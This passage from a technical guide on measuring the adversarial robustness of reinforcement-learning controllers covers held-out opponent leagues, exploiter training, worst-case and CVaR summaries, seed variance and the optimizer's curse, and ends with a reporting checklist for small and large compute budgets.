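They also found that scores from three games per opponent barely predicted scores from 20 to 40 games, with a rank correlation of 0.11. A league test with only a few games per opponent could therefore misidentify the worst matchup. The held-out opponents are also a limited test because people wrote them by hand, as they did the strategies used in evolution, and none of them trained to exploit the final programs. The competition supplied opponents from other teams, and a FAMOU program came third in simulation and first on hardware.

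### Building a held-out league

These studies suggest the following procedure:

1. Record the lineage of every available policy, including the policy it started from and the opponents it practised against.
2. Before training the controller, reserve whole lineages for the test. If a policy descends from a training opponent or has practised against one, it belongs with the training opponents.
3. Add scripted opponents and, where possible, people. Scripts take little compute and share no training history with the controller, and people can change their plans between games.
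4. Freeze the controller together with its search budget and any other setting that affects its choices. Play the same number of games from each side.
5. Report the average and the worst matchup, with the number of games behind each. Replay the worst matchup on fresh games.
6. Train exploiters against the frozen controller from several starting points, apply the strength checks from the previous section, and report the strongest exploiter on a separate line with its number of training steps.

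Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used a similar mix of opponents, though without a reserved league. Their controller, Solly, learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play. In the smallest two-player version, it had these results:

| Opponent | Hands | Solly's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, a language model | 1,000 | 60% |
| OpenAI o3, a language model trained to reason | 1,000 | 55% |
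| Elite human players | 100 | 48% |
| Exploiter trained against frozen Solly | 1,000 | 44% |

The four rates average about 52 per cent, which would suggest a slight edge for Solly, but an opponent who knows Solly's habits can beat it, as the exploiter did. The human result is less certain. With 100 hands, its standard error is about 5 percentage points, so Solly's true win rate against these players could be above or below half.

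Solly's exploitability is at least about 6 percentage points if both players bid first equally often, far below the 47 found for KataGo. But the exploiter trained for only a million steps, so a stronger one might win more. Dewey and colleagues also tried a larger exploiter network, but it did no better, which is some evidence that network size did not limit the attack.

An invented example shows how to read a complete held-out league. Suppose that a controller wins 92 per cent of its games against the league it trained in, and the evaluator then obtains these results:

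| Opponent | Games | Controller's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent from a reserved league | 500 | 71% |
| Exploiter from the same reserved league | 500 | 58% |
| Scripted attacker | 500 | 94% |
| Scripted defender | 500 | 89% |
| Three experienced people | 60 | 63% |
| New exploiter, trained for 20 million steps | 500 | 12% |

The controller averages 75 per cent against the first five opponents and 58 per cent in its worst matchup. The result against people has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, so people may be the harder opponents, but it would take more games to tell.

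The new exploiter lowers the upper bound on the worst-case win rate to about 12 per cent. The evaluator can interpret this result by playing the exploiter against the other opponents. If the exploiter also beats the reserved main agent and the human players, it is a strong player and the controller may lack general skill. If the exploiter loses even to the scripted defender, the controller has a weakness that a poor player can use, and the evaluator can look for it in recordings of the games the controller lost.

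## Combining the tests into one robustness report

After the tests, an evaluator may have one controller's returns against hundreds of adversaries. The evaluator has to reduce them to a few numbers for the report, and the choice of summary can determine which controller looks better.

### Mean, minimum and CVaR

In a hypothetical example, two controllers face the same ten adversaries under the same disturbance budget. Controller A earns 3,000 against each of nine adversaries and 200 against the tenth. Controller B earns 2,400 against each of the ten.

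| Summary | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2,720 | 2,400 |
| CVaR, worst 20 per cent | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Minimum | 200 | 2,400 |

Here CVaR averages over the worst fraction α of adversaries. Sort the N returns from lowest to highest as J₁, J₂, …, J_N, and let k = αN. Then

CVaR_α = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_k) / k.

With k = 1, CVaR is the minimum return, and with k = N it is the mean. For controller A it equals 3,000 − 2,800/k, which is below B's 2,400 for k ≤ 4 and above it for k ≥ 5. An evaluator who picks the level after seeing the returns can therefore make either controller look better. It is better to fix the level beforehand or to plot CVaR at every level.

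Unlike the minimum, the mean and CVaR depend on how many weak adversaries the pool contains. If the evaluator adds ten weak adversaries, against which A earns 3,000, the worst 20 per cent covers four adversaries and A's CVaR rises from 1,600 to 2,300. CVaR is still useful alongside the minimum because it helps show whether the controller loses to one adversary or to many.

The same disagreement occurs with real controllers. Andam and colleagues ran five controllers against 432 adversaries from one of the attacks in their large search. The controller that ranked first by both mean and median had its performance reduced to almost nothing by some adversaries, while another controller had no such failures.

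Andam and colleagues plotted CVaR on Walker2d at levels from 1 to 10 per cent. Advis did better than SA-Reg up to about 2 per cent, and worse above that. If the curves pool all 2,328 adversaries, 2 per cent is the worst 47. SA-Reg resembles controller A, with a few disastrous results and good ones otherwise. They recommend a low CVaR level where rare failures are unacceptable, and a higher one where performance against ordinary attacks also matters.

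A change in ranking from one measure to another can also be noise. In a smaller test on the Hopper with another learning algorithm, SA-Reg scored higher than Radial on the minimum (992 against 955) but lower on CVaR at 5 per cent (999 against 1,016). Most of the standard deviations were larger than these differences.

### Three sources of spread

Returns vary between episodes, between controllers trained with different seeds, and between adversaries trained with different seeds. A "±" in a results table can refer to any of these variations. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard deviation over 50 episodes. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) tests the controller from the median training seed for 20 episodes, so its averages do not show how much returns vary between training seeds.

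For variation across episodes, the evaluator should report the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of episodes. One of Liu and colleagues' Hopper controllers earned an average of 1,232 under attack, with a standard deviation of 350, which gives a standard error of about 50 over 50 episodes. The average for this controller against this adversary is therefore fairly well known, but a controller trained from another seed might earn 600 or 2,000.

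Controller seeds matter when the report makes a claim about a training method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote". Suppose that five controllers have lowest returns of 900, 1,150, 700, 1,300 and 950 against the adversaries they face. The mean is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 232. The standard deviation describes how much controllers differ, while a confidence interval describes how well the evaluator knows their mean. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) recommends reporting both where appropriate and computes the 95 per cent interval as

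mean ± 1.96 × (standard deviation / √n).

Here that gives 1,000 ± 203. The factor 1.96 is too small for five controllers, and the usual correction for small samples replaces it with 2.78, which widens the interval to ± 288.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed scores, were too narrow with only three runs. *Position* (2024) concluded that reliable comparisons of algorithms across several tasks need at least 100 seeds per algorithm and task. Few projects can train 100 controllers, so a report should list every controller's result. If the engineer will install the controller that scored 900, that score matters more than the mean score of 1,000 across all the controllers.

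Adversary seeds should be treated differently because a failed attack is not evidence that the controller is robust. Suppose ten new adversaries train against one frozen controller. Three reduce its return to between 900 and 1,000, and the other seven leave it above 1,900. The report should give the lowest return and say that three of the ten runs came within 100 of it. An average over all ten would mostly measure how often the attack fails.

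The evaluator should also take each controller's minimum across attacks before averaging over controllers. Suppose one controller earns 300 against the first type of attack and 2,700 against the second, while another earns 2,700 and 300. Averaging over controllers first gives 1,500 for each attack, and so a minimum of 1,500, even though each controller earns only 300 against one of the attacks.

### Why the lowest score needs a second run

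The lowest of many noisy averages usually belongs to an adversary that is harmful, but the average is also low partly by chance. The same problem occurs in reverse in decision analysis, where people choose the option with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a two-line proof, which also works for the minimum. Let Ĵ_i be the measured average against adversary i and J_i its true value, and let h be the adversary that is truly the harshest. The smallest measured average can't exceed Ĵ_h, so its expected value can't exceed the expected value of Ĵ_h, which is J_h:

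E[min Ĵ_i] ≤ J_h = min J_i.

The error grows with the number of adversaries that are about equally harmful. If all are equally harmful and the noise is Gaussian, the lowest average is too low by 0.85 standard errors on average with three adversaries and by 1.54 with ten, according to Smith and Winkler's figures, reproduced by Ben-Haim. With a standard deviation of 300 and 20 episodes per adversary, the standard error is 67, so the lowest of ten averages would be about 103 too low. With 100 episodes each, it would be about 46 too low. If one adversary is far harsher than the rest, the error almost disappears because noise no longer determines which average is lowest.

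Hopper returns often fall into two clusters, so Gaussian figures may mislead. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, prove limits that hold for any distribution with finite variance. If M averages have independent errors with variances that add up to V, the expected error of the extreme one is at most

√((M − 1)/(2M)) × √V.

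For the ten averages above, V = 10 × 4,500 = 45,000 and the limit is 142, compared with 103 for Gaussian noise. The limit rises to 191 if the errors may be positively correlated, as they usually are when every adversary is tested from the same starting positions.

Sharing starting positions can still be worthwhile despite the higher limit, because positive correlation tends to reduce the actual error. An easy start raises every average together and does not change which is lowest. When Viakhirev and colleagues used 64 test questions to choose the best of eight language-model configurations, the winner's score was 3.1 percentage points too high if all eight answered the same 64 questions, and 18.9 points too high if each answered its own eight. But most of this difference may come from having eight times as many answers per configuration. In a simulator, every adversary needs its own episodes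 anyway, so an evaluator should expect a smaller gain from sharing.

Rerunning the harshest adversary on fresh episodes removes this error. If the return averaged 840 over the first 20 episodes and 900 over 200 new ones, the report should list 900. The expected value of the new average is the true return against a permitted adversary, so it cannot be below the worst-case return W. The expected value of the first minimum could be. Retraining the same attack from new seeds instead measures how easily someone could find it again.

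### A complete report for one controller

In the invented report below, every adversary has the same disturbance budget, and the last two figures come from second runs. All standard errors are about 20.

| Condition | Return | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 3,300 | 200 episodes |
| Random disturbances | 3,100 | 300 episodes |
| Co-trained adversary | 3,000 | 200 episodes |
| Worst saved adversary | 1,700 | Harshest of 9 |
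| Worst new adversary | 900 | Harshest of 10 |

The co-trained score overstates robustness by at least 3,000 − 900 = 2,100, apart from sampling error. The table's third row was already a warning, because the co-trained adversary does only slightly more harm than random disturbances. Either that adversary was weak or the controller learned to resist its particular attacks.

The saved adversaries account for 1,300 of the 2,100 points. They trained against other controllers, so this controller shares at least part of its weakness with them. The remaining 800 points could come from a weakness specific to this controller or from a better search by the new adversary. Running the new adversary against the other controllers would help to tell which. If it hurts them equally, the weakness is common and the saved adversaries missed it.

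Liu and colleagues' results show a similar pattern for a Hopper controller trained with ATLA, the alternating method of Zhang and colleagues. Its return was 3,291 undisturbed, 3,165 with random sensor errors, and 2,244, 1,772 and 1,232 under three learned attacks. Without the last attack, an evaluator would have overestimated its worst-case return by at least 540 points. The table has no score against the co-trained adversary, so it doesn't show how much that score would overstate the worst-case return.

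Other combinations of scores call for other conclusions. These are invented too:

| Undisturbed | Random | Co-trained | Worst saved | Worst new | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 | 3,100 | 3,000 | 1,700 | 2,400 | The new attack failed |
| 3,300 | 3,100 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 1,100 | The co-trained score was about right |
| 2,600 | 2,500 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,200 | The controller relies on its partner's pushes |
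| 3,300 | 1,400 | 3,000 | 1,300 | 1,200 | The controller fails in ordinary conditions |
| 3,300 | 3,200 | 3,100 | 3,050 | 3,000 | The controller is robust, or every attack is weak |

In the first row, the new adversary could have learned to do what the saved one does if both observe the same things and have similar networks, so a well-trained new adversary should lower the return to 1,700 or less. The evaluator should keep 1,700 as the bound and start another training run from the saved adversary.

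The last row is the hardest to interpret. Before calling the controller robust, the evaluator has to show that the same attacks defeat a controller known to be weak.

### The dispute over worst-case figures

Liu and colleagues argue that research has concentrated too much on the worst attack. They share the earlier objection that preparing for this attack can reduce everyday performance. They also argue that it may rarely occur, because it is hard to learn and because an attacker may first have to break into well-protected sensors, which limits how often and how strongly it can interfere.

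They propose a measure called regret. The controller may change its policy between episodes, using the returns it has received so far. If it uses policy π_t in episode t against adversary ν_t, its regret after T episodes is

max over π of Σ [J(π, ν_t) − J(π_t, ν_t)],

the return it lost by not using the best single policy throughout. Low regret requires good performance against whichever adversaries actually appear, strong or weak. Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can efficiently guarantee low regret in general when the comparison includes every possible policy. Their method, PROTECTED, therefore prepares a small set of policies, five in the main experiments, and shifts towards those that earn the most.

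Their experiments only partly support the claim that preparing for the worst attack lowers undisturbed return. On HalfCheetah, the older method with the best result under its harshest attack also had the lowest undisturbed return. On Hopper, the same method was the best of the older ones on both measures. Andam and colleagues' results are also mixed. Advis had the lowest undisturbed return on Hopper and the highest under attack, but on Walker2d Radial had the lowest undisturbed return and still did badly under attack, so a low undisturbed return doesn't guarantee robustness.

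PROTECTED had the highest undisturbed return and the highest worst return on all four robots tested. On Walker2d, it earned 6,319 undisturbed and 5,803 under the harshest attack, compared with 4,156 and 2,722 for WocaR. This suggests that the trade-off between undisturbed and worst return comes partly from using one fixed policy. But PROTECTED needed up to 800 episodes to settle on the right policy against an unknown attacker, which is too many for a robot that could break in its first fall. Evaluators of such a system should freeze the rule for switching policies and report the first episodes separately.

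Reporting more than the worst case answers Liu and colleagues' objection. The undisturbed return measures how well the controller works under normal conditions, the return under random disturbances measures how well it copes with expected disturbances, and the worst return shows the most harm any tested adversary has done. None of these can replace another. In the wind-farm study by Quick and colleagues, controllers trained against the zoo of earlier adversaries did best in nearly every round when tested without an adversary, while the arms race produced the controller with the best worst case. An operator choosing between these controllers needs both results.

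Reporting the figures side by side lets readers apply their own estimate of the risk. Suppose controller A meets its harshest adversary in a fraction q of episodes, with a return of 200 in those and 3,000 in the rest. Its average return is 3,000 − 2,800q, which exceeds B's 2,400 if q is below about 21 per cent. Someone who expects attacks in 1 per cent of episodes would therefore choose A, unless a single fall could destroy the machine.

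### A checklist for small and large budgets

The search for new adversaries uses most of the compute. Each adversary took 36 minutes in Andam and colleagues' tests. At that rate, ten adversaries need about 6 CPU-hours. Three types of attack, with 56 settings per type and three seeds per setting, make 504 adversaries and need about 300 CPU-hours. The sentences in the last column use the invented scores above and the small budget, except in the last row. The other numbers in the table are suggestions.

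| Step | Small budget | Large budget | What the report may say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the disturbance budget, reserve test adversaries, freeze the controller | Same for both | Same for both | "The evaluator chose the limits and test adversaries before scoring the controller." |
| 2. Run it undisturbed | 200 episodes | 1,000 episodes | "Without disturbances, it earns about 3,300." |
| 3. Apply random disturbances and change the physics | 300 trials, a few masses and frictions | 3,000 trials, a full grid | "Under the random disturbances described, it earns about 3,100." |
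| 4. Run the co-trained adversary | Final version | Final version and earlier checkpoints | "It earns about 3,000 against the adversary it trained with." |
| 5. Run saved adversaries, then rerun the harshest | 9 from three runs | 50 or more from several algorithms | "One of nine saved adversaries lowers its return to about 1,700, so its worst-case return is at most about that." |
| 6. Train new adversaries, check the attack on a weak controller, then rerun the harshest | Two types of attack, five settings each | Three types, 56 settings, three seeds each | "The strongest attack found in ten training runs lowers its return to about 900, so its worst-case return is at most about that." |
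| 7. Repeat the tests on controllers from other seeds | Omit, and limit every claim to this controller | Five or more controllers | "Five controllers trained by this method had lowest measured returns between 700 and 1,300." |
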